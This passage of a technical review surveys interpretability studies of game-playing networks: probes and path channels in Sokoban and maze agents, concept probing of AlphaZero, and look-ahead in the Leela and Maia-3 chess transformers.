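This conclusion fits the numbers very well for box pushes at layer 2. It needs some qualification at layers 1 and 3, where using the patch closes about half the gap between the one-square probe's score and a perfect score. At those layers, some of the information a linear probe can use lies in the neighbouring columns. These columns hold their own squares' push directions, which could help the probe because routes are continuous. For example, a box that will leave the square to the west by moving right must arrive at the probed square. Some channels may also store a map shifted by a square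 or so, as Taufeeque and colleagues found in their network. The agent therefore need not be spreading one square's push direction over several positions.

A move joins two squares, so an agent could store it at either one. Bush and colleagues tested this by reversing the two targets, so that probes predicted the direction in which the agent would leave a square and the direction from which a box would arrive. One-square probes did moderately worse on the agent's exit direction than on its approach direction, and slightly worse on a box's arrival than on its departure. The researchers had expected this from the rules of the game. An agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square, so the original targets place the agent's step and the box's movement at the same square.

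They also simplified the targets by dropping direction, leaving only whether the agent would visit a square or push a box off it. Scores rose only slightly, so the original probes had been recovering the directions as well as the squares on the route.

The same researchers fitted new probes to copies of the agent saved every million steps during early training. Scores for both targets rose mostly within the first 50 million steps. The position axis and weight sharing were there from the start, so they cannot alone explain the rise. Training had to produce the feature, but the layout available for it already matched the board. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built as a ResNet, a convolutional network without the DRC's memory.

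### Channels that are already maps

Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in the maze solver that track the cheese. The cheese is already visible in the network's input, a 64-by-64 colour image, so mapping it takes little computation. Taufeeque and colleagues describe channels that are more surprising because they map future moves. The researchers sorted all 96 channels of the hidden state, 32 per layer, into groups.

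| Group | Channels | What the activations mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, at the agent's own square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The agent's next move, at every square |
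| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | No pattern that the researchers could identify |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are called path channels. Reading a route from them means finding the squares where, for example, a "box right" channel is strongly active. In some channels, the activations on those squares are strongly negative instead of positive.

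Each direction has several channels, partly because they cover different time spans. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels predict moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network store two plans for the same square. If one box must move right across a square and another must later move down across it, the long-term "box down" channel becomes active there well before the first box has passed. The short-term "box down" channel takes over only afterwards. The probe target in Bush and colleagues covers only the next push from each square, so it would not include the second crossing until the first was over.

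The pooled next action channels are an exception to the layout. Each has high values across the grid when the agent is about to move in that channel's direction, so its value at a square does not describe that square. A position axis makes it easy to store a fact about a square at that square, but a network can also use the same array to store a fact about the whole situation. In this network, the output stage reads the next move from these pooled channels.

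The labels are approximations. To check them, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activations from 17 maps, five of what is on the board and 12 of future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.51 for agent-movement channels and 0.40 for unlabelled channels. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because the maps contain only zeros and ones while real activations grow and fade as a plan develops. Even so, the gap between some labelled channels and the unlabelled ones is modest, so the case for the labels depends more on experiments that change the activations.

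### Why a single channel can carry meaning

The operation that the network performs between its convolutions favours meaningful single channels. The success of a shared probe does not explain why single channels are meaningful, because the probe would work just as well if every push direction were a mixture of channels.

An elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each number separately, makes individual channels special in a way that arbitrary mixtures of them are not. One example is the ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If two channels hold 1 and −1 at some square, a ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives about 1.41 and 0, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives 1 and −1. The next layer's weights could undo the rotation exactly if there were no ReLU, but they generally cannot when there is one.

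The DRC has more of these operations than most networks. In its update equations, *f*, *j* and *o* act separately on each channel at each square. If "push right" and "push down" occupy separate channels, the network can suppress one plan at a square without affecting the other. If both plans were spread over the same two channels, changing either channel's multiplier would affect both.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a channel that works this way. While a box still has to cross a square to the right, the short-term "right" channel inhibits the *j* values of the short-term "down" channel at that square. When the push is done, the inhibition ends and the later plan can enter. The multipliers also matter to the whole network. Replacing *i*, *j* or *o* with its average value left the agent unable to solve any level, although doing the same to *f* reduced its performance by less than 3%.

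The same network's encoder lacks these operations, and its channels are harder to interpret. It consists of two convolutions with no nonlinearity between them, so its intermediate channels could be mixed in many equivalent ways. The researchers therefore multiplied the encoder's weights together with the weights applied to its output, rather than trying to interpret the encoder's weights individually. This gave single 9-by-9 filters from the image to each ConvLSTM layer. These filters have a visible structure. For example, some respond to boxes and targets in ways that start a route.

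Even with elementwise operations, some changes to the channels leave the network's output the same. One can renumber the channels and reorder the weights to match. Because tanh is an odd function, one can also flip the sign of a DRC channel and adjust the weights to compensate, except where the pooling shortcut takes a maximum. It is therefore not surprising that some path channels mark moves with negative values.

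Evidence from repeated training supports this explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRCs that started from different random weights. They searched automatically for channels that predict moves in one direction, allowing either sign and small spatial shifts, and found 28 to 36 in each network. If all mixtures were equally good, single channels would be unlikely to line up with single directions in run after run.

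The argument still supports only a tendency, since 29 of the 96 channels in the main network combine several directions and another 21 have no label. The argument also applies only to the channel axis, so it doesn't show whether a channel means the same thing at every square.

### Changing what a location holds

When Mini and colleagues replaced the maze solver's cheese maps, its choice at the fork in the route changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% in the control with the cheese in the same place. The contrast was weaker when they averaged the change in action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes and compared the 11 cheese channels with 11 others picked at random.

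| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location matters only when the chosen channels are replaced, as it should. But replacing them causes most of the same change even when the cheese has not moved. Averaging over all squares probably dilutes the effect of location. These mazes have no loops, so two goals call for different moves only at squares on the path between them. The researchers also note that their average cannot distinguish many small changes from a few decisive ones. Still, the channels appear to carry more than the cheese's location.

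The researchers also measured how well setting a single activation in channel 55, here to +5.5, steers the agent to a target in mazes without cheese. They multiplied the probabilities of the correct action at each step of the shortest path and took the *t*-th root, where *t* is the number of steps:

*P* = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

This is a typical probability per step, so long and short paths can be compared. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all reachable squares was 0.647. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 raised it to 0.695.

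These figures don't measure how often the agent arrives. If the probability were 0.647 at every step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without error only about 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so about 2.6% of the time. It could still arrive after a detour, which the measure does not count.

Steering worked best for targets near the path from the start to the top-right corner, and less well in larger mazes. Part of this limit comes from how the agent uses a location, since even the unmodified agent tends to ignore real cheese that is far from the corner or from the fork in the route. Using three such distances, the researchers correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

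But placing real cheese at the target steered the agent better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways they did not find. The 11 channels are therefore a redundant and incomplete record of its location.

In another experiment, they subtracted the whole activation array for a maze without cheese from the array for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the agent's activations as it moved through the maze often made it behave as if the cheese were hidden. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original location. A general signal that cheese is present would have worked wherever the cheese was. Adding the vector did not make the agent seek cheese more strongly.

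For the Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues edited chosen squares by adding the probe's weight vector for the class they wanted there. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the "never" vector along the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent made the corresponding move. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

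There were 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box. Each set of 200 came from 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections. The control added random vectors of similar length at the same squares. The table gives average success rates over five sets of vectors, with standard deviations for the random ones.

| Layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
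|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 56.2% | 31.5% ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 72.7% | 30.9% ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% ± 37.9 | 80.6% | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The same few vectors worked at whichever squares a level required, which is evidence that the agent itself uses a common code across squares. But the random-vector controls also succeeded surprisingly often. Their large standard deviations mean that some random vectors redirected the agent in many levels and others in few. Apparently, disturbing the right squares can be enough to divert the agent from the short route, regardless of the vector used. The evidence is clearest for boxes at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

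When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, success rates fell much more for the agent's path than for the box's. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares. Another experiment used levels that the agent fails unless it has extra time before its first move. Adding direction vectors at one or two points let it solve some of them without the extra time, so the written plans can improve its play as well as worsen it.

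In the first of two tests of their path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Because the groups differ in size, they also repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, which gave a drop of 41.3%.

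This test measures memory, so it does not rank the channels by importance. Removing the past value of a channel that the network recomputes at every step has little effect, even if the agent's next move depends on that channel. The pooled next-action channels are among the 37 with the small drop, yet they control the agent's next move almost completely.

In the second test, the researchers edited channels according to their labels and counted how often, over 10,000 steps of play, the agent switched to an action they had chosen. They compared the results with those of edits based on linear probes.

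| What the researchers edited | Chosen action taken |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

No probe result is directly comparable to the 88.1% for all movement channels. For boxes alone, the channels reach 86.3% (margin 2.1 points) and the probes 82.5% (margin 2.5 points), so the channels have at most a small advantage. For the agent's movement, the channels have a large advantage, 53.2% against 20.7%. Both of these figures are low partly because the agent-movement channels affect behaviour only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not exclude the other cases.

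Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to probes giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so editing along the probe's direction also disturbs channels that play no part in the plan. This is plausible for the agent's moves, but for box moves the probe was nearly as good a guide to what the network uses.

### AlphaZero's concepts describe the whole board

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the first large probing study of AlphaZero's chess network, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether the network had learned concepts that human players use, even though it had never seen a human game. They defined a concept as a function that assigns one number to a complete chess position, rather than to a particular square. For example, the function for the bishop pair returns 1 if the side to move has a bishop on each colour of square,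 and 0 otherwise. Other functions give piece mobility, king safety, or the overall score from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program.

AlphaZero's network has 20 residual blocks. Each adds the result of two convolutions to its input, applies a ReLU, and outputs an 8 by 8 by 256 array of 16,384 activations. The researchers fitted a linear probe to all 16,384 activations at once for every concept and block, and repeated this for copies of the network saved during training. These are whole-board probes, in the terms used for Sokoban. The journal version, published under the same title (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), defines concepts and probes the same way.

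With about 100,000 training positions and 16,384 weights, such a probe could easily fit chance patterns in the data. The researchers therefore added a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives most weights to zero. They scored predictions of continuous concepts by *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The probe for Stockfish's overall score had an *r*² above 0.75 after block 10 once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Controls that used the raw input or random target values helped rule out trivial explanations.

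These results provide little evidence about where the network stores information. Shuffling all 16,384 activations in the same way for every board position and refitting the probe would give exactly the same score, because the probe doesn't use information about which activations share a square or a channel.

The orderly layout can even make the sparse probe do worse. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical channel that is positive at the opposing queen's square if the player can capture her, and zero everywhere else. This channel fully determines whether a queen capture is possible, but a linear whole-board probe needs a positive weight at each of the 64 squares to read it. If half of the positions contain such a capture, a given square has one in only about 0.8% of positions on average. At the rarer squares, the gain in accuracy may be smaller than the sparsity penalty, in which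 case the probe leaves those weights at zero and misses the captures there. A shared probe could read the same channel with a single weight, and the maximum of its 64 outputs would show whether a capture is possible anywhere on the board.

A low score for one of these concepts can therefore reflect a mismatch between the probe and a location-indexed feature. The researchers raise the same possibility for pawn concepts, which often had low scores. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, which may make a sparse probe less suitable.

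### Recovering square maps from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues also examined the activations without naming concepts in advance, and here they did use the layout. They cut each 8-by-8-by-256 array into 64 rows of 256 numbers, one row for each square. They then looked for a small set of channel patterns that could rebuild every row by addition alone. This technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates the activations *Z* as

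*Z* ≈ Ω*F*

where *F* contains 36 patterns of 256 numbers and Ω contains 36 weights for each square. All entries of both matrices are zero or positive. This suits AlphaZero because its blocks end with a ReLU and so never pass on negative values. The researchers fitted the patterns to 10,000 positions at a time, which gives 640,000 rows.

The patterns in *F* are the same for every square, like the weights of a shared probe. Unlike a probe, the method uses no labels and finds whatever patterns best reconstruct the activations. For each pattern, the 64 weights in Ω form an 8-by-8 picture that can be laid over the board. The researchers then have to work out what, if anything, the picture shows.

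Some pictures have a clear interpretation. One from the first block marks squares that the player's pieces can reach along a diagonal toward the upper right, up to three squares away, and later blocks extend this range. Another, from the third block, is darker on squares that more of the opponent's pieces can reach. A third picture seems to mark good destinations for the player's next move, such as the square of an undefended queen.

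The method would produce an 8-by-8 picture for each pattern even if the activations were unrelated to the squares at the matching positions. McGrath and colleagues call this alignment a strong assumption, one that the architecture encourages but does not enforce. The evidence is that some pictures match the pieces and their possible moves on many different boards. But the researchers selected these examples from 720 patterns, 36 in each of 20 blocks, and could not explain most of the patterns in the later blocks. They say an interpretation needs quantitative checks, ideally by changing the input, before it counts as established.

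Their other method starts from a single activation *z* and asks which pieces tend to be on the board when it is high. For each entry *x* of the input, they computed the covariance

cov(*z*, *x*) = E[*z x*] − E[*z*] E[*x*]

where E is the average over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. The input has one 8-by-8 plane for each type of piece on each side, so the covariances also form maps. A strong value on the opposing pawns' plane at e5, for example, means that *z* is usually higher when such a pawn stands there.

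The researchers computed covariance maps for activations at the position of e4. In the first block, the maps mostly show groups of pieces on and around that square. Some also show distant pieces, because certain arrangements occur together in real games. For example, one activation responds to a cluster of pieces typical of openings, and its map includes rooks on a1 and a8, where rooks usually still stand at that stage. An activation therefore does not necessarily depend on a distant piece that appears in its covariance map.

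At e4, one channel responds to opposing pawns in the centre from the first of the 20 blocks to the last. Another responds first to an opposing bishop in the centre, later to an opposing pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3 that attacks e4. Each block adds its result to its input at the same position and in the same channel. This makes it easy for a feature to stay in place, but what a channel responds to can still change, as it does in the second channel.

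AlphaZero's output is also laid out like the board. Its policy head produces an 8-by-8-by-73 array, with 73 kinds of move for each starting square. McGrath and colleagues describe the head as two convolutions with 1-by-1 windows, so it scores a move from the activations at the piece's starting square, using the same weights for every square. Training therefore directly favors weights that bring information about a move to that square by the last block.

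The factor maps and covariances make it likely that one could read some facts about AlphaZero's board square by square, at least in the early blocks, but they do not show how accurately. McGrath and colleagues did not fit a labelled probe to single columns of activations or edit the activations to see whether the network's moves would change.

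## Reading board positions from square tokens

Jenner and colleagues applied a shared probe and edits to single squares, the two tests missing for AlphaZero, to a transformer from Leela Chess Zero. Later studies have repeated and extended their work.

### From bitmaps to tokens

Leela normally pairs its network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues left out the search and studied the move the network ranks highest after processing the board once. The network has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, and it represents each square with 768 numbers. Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million for the same network. It learned to imitate the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network. A bot using a slightly smaller network without search reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess,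 far above most amateurs.

The board enters the network as 12 bitmaps, one for each type of piece on each side. The bitmap for the player's knights, for example, is an 8-by-8 grid with a 1 wherever one of those knights stands and 0 elsewhere. Each square therefore has 12 numbers, one from each bitmap, which are all 0 if the square is empty and include a single 1 if it is occupied. A learned layer combines these numbers with the square's position code and some facts that are the same for every square, such as castling rights, to form the square's token.

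Before the first transformer layer, no information has passed between squares, so the token for h4 contains only what stands on h4, where h4 is on the board, and a few facts about the whole game. It cannot contain the fact that a bishop elsewhere attacks h4, or that a rook will soon move there. If the vector for h4 contains such a fact at a later layer, the transformer layers must have computed it.

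The original network also receives the seven previous positions, which makes it awkward to change one detail of a board because the history would have to change too. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained the network a little further, until it played equally well without the history, and used this version in their experiments.

### Puzzles and corrupted boards

To test whether Leela stores information about a future move on that move's squares, researchers need to know which future moves matter. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles from the Lichess database, which lists the best continuation for each puzzle. In each one, only one move preserves the player's advantage. They count each side's turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

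They started with about 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 (2.5%). To find puzzles that are hard to solve from simple patterns, they used a much smaller convolutional Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, as a filter. They dropped a puzzle if the small network gave any of the player's moves in the solution a probability above 10%. They also required the full network to give each of those moves at least 50%, because if Leela fails a puzzle, nobody knows which line to look for in its activations. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because without a nearly forced reply, the third move would depend on what the opponent chose.

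Activation patching also requires a corrupted copy of each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle, each made by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the candidates that pushed Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but hardly lowered the small network's probability for it. They discarded changes that made the position clearly better for the player, since these often just introduce an even stronger move. From the rest, they chose the candidate that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

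This procedure tends to exclude obvious changes, such as a new pawn that attacks the square where the player's piece would land. The remaining changes matter for reasons the small network fails to detect, so they are more likely to affect whatever Leela computes about later moves.

### Patching one square at a time

The researchers patched each square at each layer in turn and measured the fall in the log odds of the right move. The log odds of a move with probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so a probability of 50% gives log odds of 0. The table gives the results for layer 10. In the table, "target" means the square on which a piece lands.

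| Square patched at layer 10 | Average fall in log odds | What a probability of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Third move's target | 1.88 ± 0.04 | 13% |
| Most influential other square | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 37% |

The "other" squares are the 61 left after excluding the targets of the first and third moves and the square where the two boards differ. The researchers took the largest effect among these 61 in each puzzle, then averaged over puzzles. This is a demanding comparison, but the effect for the third move's target is still more than three times as large.

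The most important square changes with depth. In the puzzle with the knight move to g6 and the rook's checkmate on h4, the corrupted board differs from the original only on h6. Patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, h4 becomes important in the middle layers, and g6 has the largest effect in the late layers. The averages over all puzzles show the same pattern. The middle-layer effect of h4 is more informative than the early and late effects, which are expected because h6 is the square that was changed and g6 is one of the two squares the output head uses to score the knight move.

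The experiment also answers the worry that probes on board games may find only leftover input. The contents of h4 are identical on the two boards, so the vectors for h4 can differ only because earlier layers have brought in the effects of the change on h6. Overwriting h4 therefore replaces something the network has computed, and since this changes the preferred move, later layers must use it.

Patching can't show whether the vector for h4 indicates that a rook will land there or only that the square is safe for a rook. Jenner and colleagues had expected to find information about a future move on either its starting square or its target. They found it mainly on the target and do not know why. They also found no comparable effect for the target of the opponent's move. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not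 make the player's first move look worse.

### A probe that compares two squares

To test whether the activations identify the third move, Jenner and colleagues trained a bilinear probe, which multiplies information from two squares together. Its form copies the way an attention head compares squares. Let *h*(*y*) be the vector of square *y* after some layer, and let *t*₁ be the first move's target, which the researchers take from Leela's own choice of move. The probe gives every square *y* a score and turns the scores into probabilities that *y* is the third move's target:

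*s*(*y*) = (*U h*(*y*)) · (*V h*(*t*₁)) + *c*

Pr(*y*) = exp *s*(*y*) / Σ_z exp *s*(*z*), with *z* running over all 64 squares.

*U* and *V* are learned matrices that reduce 768 numbers to 32, and *c* is a learned constant. A separate probe of the same form then finds the third move's starting square from its target.

The probe applies the same matrix *V* to the first move's target, wherever it is on the board, and the same matrix *U* to each of the 64 candidate squares. It is therefore a shared probe, although it reads pairs of squares instead of single ones. The two matrices have 2 × 32 × 768 = 49,152 weights. A whole-board linear probe would need that many for each possible target, or about 3.1 million in total, and the researchers had fewer than 16,000 puzzles for training.

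On puzzles that it had not seen in training, the probe found the third move's target with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the difference comes from what Leela learned. The probe on the untrained copy probably does better than the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 squares because the copy's tokens still contain the pieces and position codes, from which a probe can learn, for instance, which squares tend to go together.

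It's less clear which of the two squares holds the information. The vector for h4 might encode that an important follow-up move lands there, and the probe checks all 64 squares for this feature. Alternatively, the vector for g6 might encode h4 as the follow-up's destination, while the vector for h4 contributes only the position code it received at the input. The formula would give h4 a high score in either case.

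The patching results support the first reading for the middle layers, where overwriting h4 alone does so much damage. But the probe is most accurate after layer 12, when the first move's target matters more than h4 in the patching tests. Much of the probe's peak accuracy may therefore come from information that has already moved to that target square. A probe that reads one square at a time, like the one for Sokoban, would help separate the two cases, but Jenner and colleagues did not fit one.

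### What the selection of puzzles limits

The filters limit these figures to hard tactical positions with one winning line that Leela finds. The probe could not reach 92% in an ordinary position with several good moves and several reasonable replies, because the third move would not be fixed in advance. The results also do not show how often Leela represents future moves in ordinary play, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it does so in every position.

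The filters also changed the mix of puzzles. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. Many of these are sacrifices, in which the player lets the opponent capture a piece. The effects are generally much stronger in such puzzles, so the average fall of 1.88 would probably be smaller in a more typical set.

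Selection is less of a problem for the comparison between squares. The researchers chose each corruption for its effect on Leela's output, regardless of which square's activations carried that effect. They took the third move's target from the puzzle database before patching anything. The filters can make all the effects larger than usual, but they don't obviously inflate the effect at this square more than at the other 61.

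### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applies the same methods to longer lines of play in the same network. Cruz labels each puzzle by the pattern of its target squares, giving each new square the next number. In a 112 puzzle, for example, the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another. The importance of a future target square depends strongly on this pattern.

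| Where the opponent's reply lands | Three-move pattern | Five-move example | Effect of patching the player's next target |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the player's previous target | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| On a new square | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| On the player's next target | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The same order holds for the third and fifth moves. For the seventh move, patching has small effects, and a probe does only slightly better than on an untrained network. So information about a move four turns ahead can be present at that move's target square, but Leela's choice doesn't always depend on the square where a future move lands. In the weak cases, the player's next move captures a piece that has just arrived on the square.

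Cruz also confirmed that starting squares matter little. Dividing the 112 puzzles by where the pieces start made no significant difference, and patching the starting squares had almost no effect in any group. Probes found the target squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares did little. Cruz suggests that Leela uses this information less directly. It is also possible that Leela does not rely on it, or that the probe is drawing on the first move's square.

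The most specific evidence comes from about 600 puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Cruz selected puzzles in which the player's first and third moves in the two lines have four different target squares, and used only corrupted boards that left both lines playable. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. General damage to Leela's play would not explain why a patch hurts one line and helps the other, so the two squares seem to hold information about their own lines. The groups are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles each, and the effect varies between them.

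### Solutions that later layers override

The first study used only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues ran the same tests on 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though some intermediate layer ranks the right move first. They call these forgotten puzzles and trace the reversal largely to late layers that favour safer moves. They used the original network with its full game history, so their results also make it unlikely that the extra training in the first study created the effect.

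The third move's target was again unusually important in the middle and late layers, until the first move's target became more important after layer 11. As a control, the researchers applied the same patch to random squares. In 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching, patching the third move's target had a larger effect than 95% of these random patches. A random square would do so in about 5% of puzzles.

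The bilinear probe reached up to 79% accuracy on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on solved ones. The researchers had to give the probe the target square of the correct first move, since Leela doesn't choose that move. Probes on untrained networks also did worse on these puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves. The squares concerned therefore contain information about the winning line even when Leela plays something else. This extends the result beyond solved puzzles, but only to other hard puzzles with nearly forced replies, 87.3% of which involve a sacrifice.

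To find the right moves at intermediate layers, Sandmann and colleagues left out everything later layers would add and passed the 64 vectors straight to Leela's output head. The head is another shared reader of pairs of squares, but it was not trained on those layers. They then had the resulting versions play one another. The version that used only the input tokens was rated 351. The rating rose to 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10 and 1,670 after layer 13, and the full network reached 2,268. The head can therefore read some useful information about moves from the squares involved early on, but most of what makes Leela strong becomes readable this way only in the last few layers.

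### Learned features in Maia-3

All these tests begin with a fact the researchers already had in mind, such as the target of the third move. Monroe and colleagues looked for features without choosing them in advance, and used ordinary human games instead of puzzles. They studied Maia-3, a family of Chessformer networks that predict human players' moves.

Their tool is a cross-layer transcoder, a small separate network that learns to reproduce what a model's feed-forward layers do. It does so through a large set of features, most of which should be zero at any one time. The researchers trained it on layers 3 and 4 of an earlier version of Maia-3, counting from 0. Let *x*(*t*) be the vector of square *t* just before one of these feed-forward layers. The transcoder computes the features of that square as

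*a*(*t*) = ReLU(*W x*(*t*) + *b* − *τ*)

where *W*, *b* and *τ* are learned. Each row of *W* is a direction in the token's vector space. The feature is active if the vector extends far enough in that direction to exceed the feature's threshold in *τ*, and it is zero otherwise.

Further learned matrices then predict the outputs of the feed-forward layers at the same square. Leaving out constants, the predictions are

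*ŷ*₃(*t*) = *D*₃₃ *a*₃(*t*)

*ŷ*₄(*t*) = *D*₃₄ *a*₃(*t*) + *D*₄₄ *a*₄(*t*)

The transcoder is called cross-layer because the features of layer 3 help to explain both layers. Training reduces the squared prediction error plus a penalty for active features. Without the penalty, the transcoder could spread each piece of information over thousands of features, which would be no easier to read than the original activations.

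The transcoder processes each square separately with the same *W*, which suits its task because the feed-forward layers it imitates also process each square separately. Each feature therefore has 64 activations on any board, one per square, which form a map. To trace a feature to squares, the researchers need only note which tokens activate it. They collected the tokens that activate each feature most strongly, marked their squares on the board, and looked for what the cases had in common.

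Monroe and colleagues report that many features correspond to familiar tactics, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. These features activate most strongly on the squares involved in the tactic. Other features made little sense from the board positions alone but became clear once the researchers knew which square had activated them. This directly supports the practical value of square tokens, since the researchers would not have had this clue if the model had spread each position over tokens unrelated to squares.

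The transcoder has 8,192 features, too many to show, so the researchers annotated the first 20 from each of the two layers. They describe these as an approximately unbiased sample because the order of features is arbitrary. This is better than picking the most attractive examples, but 40 features are only about 0.5% of the total. The researchers chose the two layers partly because early checks suggested that layers in that part of the network were the easiest to interpret, so the sample is weak evidence about the rest of the network.

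At the end of training, the transcoder had a reconstruction error of 1.6% and a sparsity of 0.90. If this sparsity means that 90% of the activations are zero, around 800 features are active on a typical square, and one readable feature would be a small part of them. Looking at only the strongest activations can also make a feature seem more specific than it is, because a feature that peaks on forks may respond more weakly to many other things.

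Each token has been through four rounds of attention by the first of these feed-forward layers, so a feature that is active on a knight's square may depend on the positions of the two pieces the knight attacks. The map shows where the network holds the result, but the information behind it may come from other squares. Monroe and colleagues did not switch features off to see whether Maia-3's predictions changed. They call their interpretability results preliminary and say that understanding how the model plans and evaluates positions will take deeper analysis.

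### Directions instead of channels

For square tokens, a learned direction is the counterpart of a channel. The 64 products *w* · *h*(*t*) for a direction *w* form an 8-by-8 map that is tied to the board as closely as a channel is. Researchers could inspect the Sokoban network's channels one by one, but they can't inspect every direction in a 768-dimensional space because there are infinitely many.

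In the Sokoban network, the elementwise operations that make single channels more likely to be meaningful act directly on the stored channels. Leela's feed-forward layers also contain an elementwise operation, a ReLU followed by squaring, but it acts on 1,024 temporary numbers inside the layer rather than on the 768 stored in each token.

Leela treats its 768 axes slightly differently. After every attention or feed-forward step, it normalizes each token's vector and multiplies each of the 768 numbers by its own learned factor, as Sandmann and colleagues describe. Freely rotating the vectors would disturb this step, so the general argument that a transformer's axes are interchangeable holds only approximately here. Unlike the Sokoban network's multipliers, however, these fixed factors don't suppress a feature on some squares and let it through on others, so they create much less pressure during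 training to reserve an axis for a single feature.

Researchers therefore need a method to choose the directions. A probe uses labelled examples to find a direction for the labelled fact. A transcoder needs no labels, but someone has to interpret its features afterwards. It can also have more features than the token has numbers. The largest version of Maia-3 has 1,024 numbers per token, so at most 1,024 directions can be perpendicular to one another. Many of the transcoder's 8,192 feature directions must overlap, so a strong feature can add a little to the readings of others. The thresholds in *τ* remove some of this interference by setting weak readings to zero.

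## How information moves between squares

In Leela's middle layers, the vector for h4 can reflect a change on h6. In the Sokoban agent, the column for an empty square can hold the direction of a future push. In both cases, the information came from other squares. A 3-by-3 convolution moves information at most one square per layer, whereas one attention layer can move it between any two squares.

### Extending a route one square at a time

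Taufeeque and colleagues could read the DRC's plan directly from its path channels, which mark future moves. This let them study how the plan grows by examining the weights between those channels. The encoder first activates a few squares of a route next to each box and target. Convolutional weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, then lengthen these fragments forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

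Let *R*(*i*, *j*) be the activation of a "box right" channel at row *i* and column *j*, and *D*(*i*, *j*) that of a "box down" channel, with rows numbered from the top. In simplified form, the kernels add this to *R*(*i*, *j*):

*a* · *R*(*i*, *j* − 1) + *b* · *R*(*i*, *j* + 1) + *c* · *D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + *d* · *D*(*i*, *j* + 1) − *w* · *D*(*i*, *j*)

The terms with *a* and *b* are the linear kernels. The term with *a* extends a route forward, because a box that moves right from column *j* − 1 arrives in column *j*, where the next push to the right would start. The term with *b* extends a route backward, because a box that will move right from column *j* + 1 may have come from column *j*. The terms with *c* and *d* are the turn kernels, which do the same for routes that change direction. For example, a box that moves down from row *i* − 1 arrives in row *i* and may then move right. The linear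 weights are larger than the turn weights, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it. In the last term, two directions compete for the same square.

Every term uses values at most one square away, so they all fit in a 3-by-3 window. The real network has several channels for each direction, and many of its kernels show this pattern with a small shift or an extra square or two. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar extension kernels in the four other DRCs they trained.

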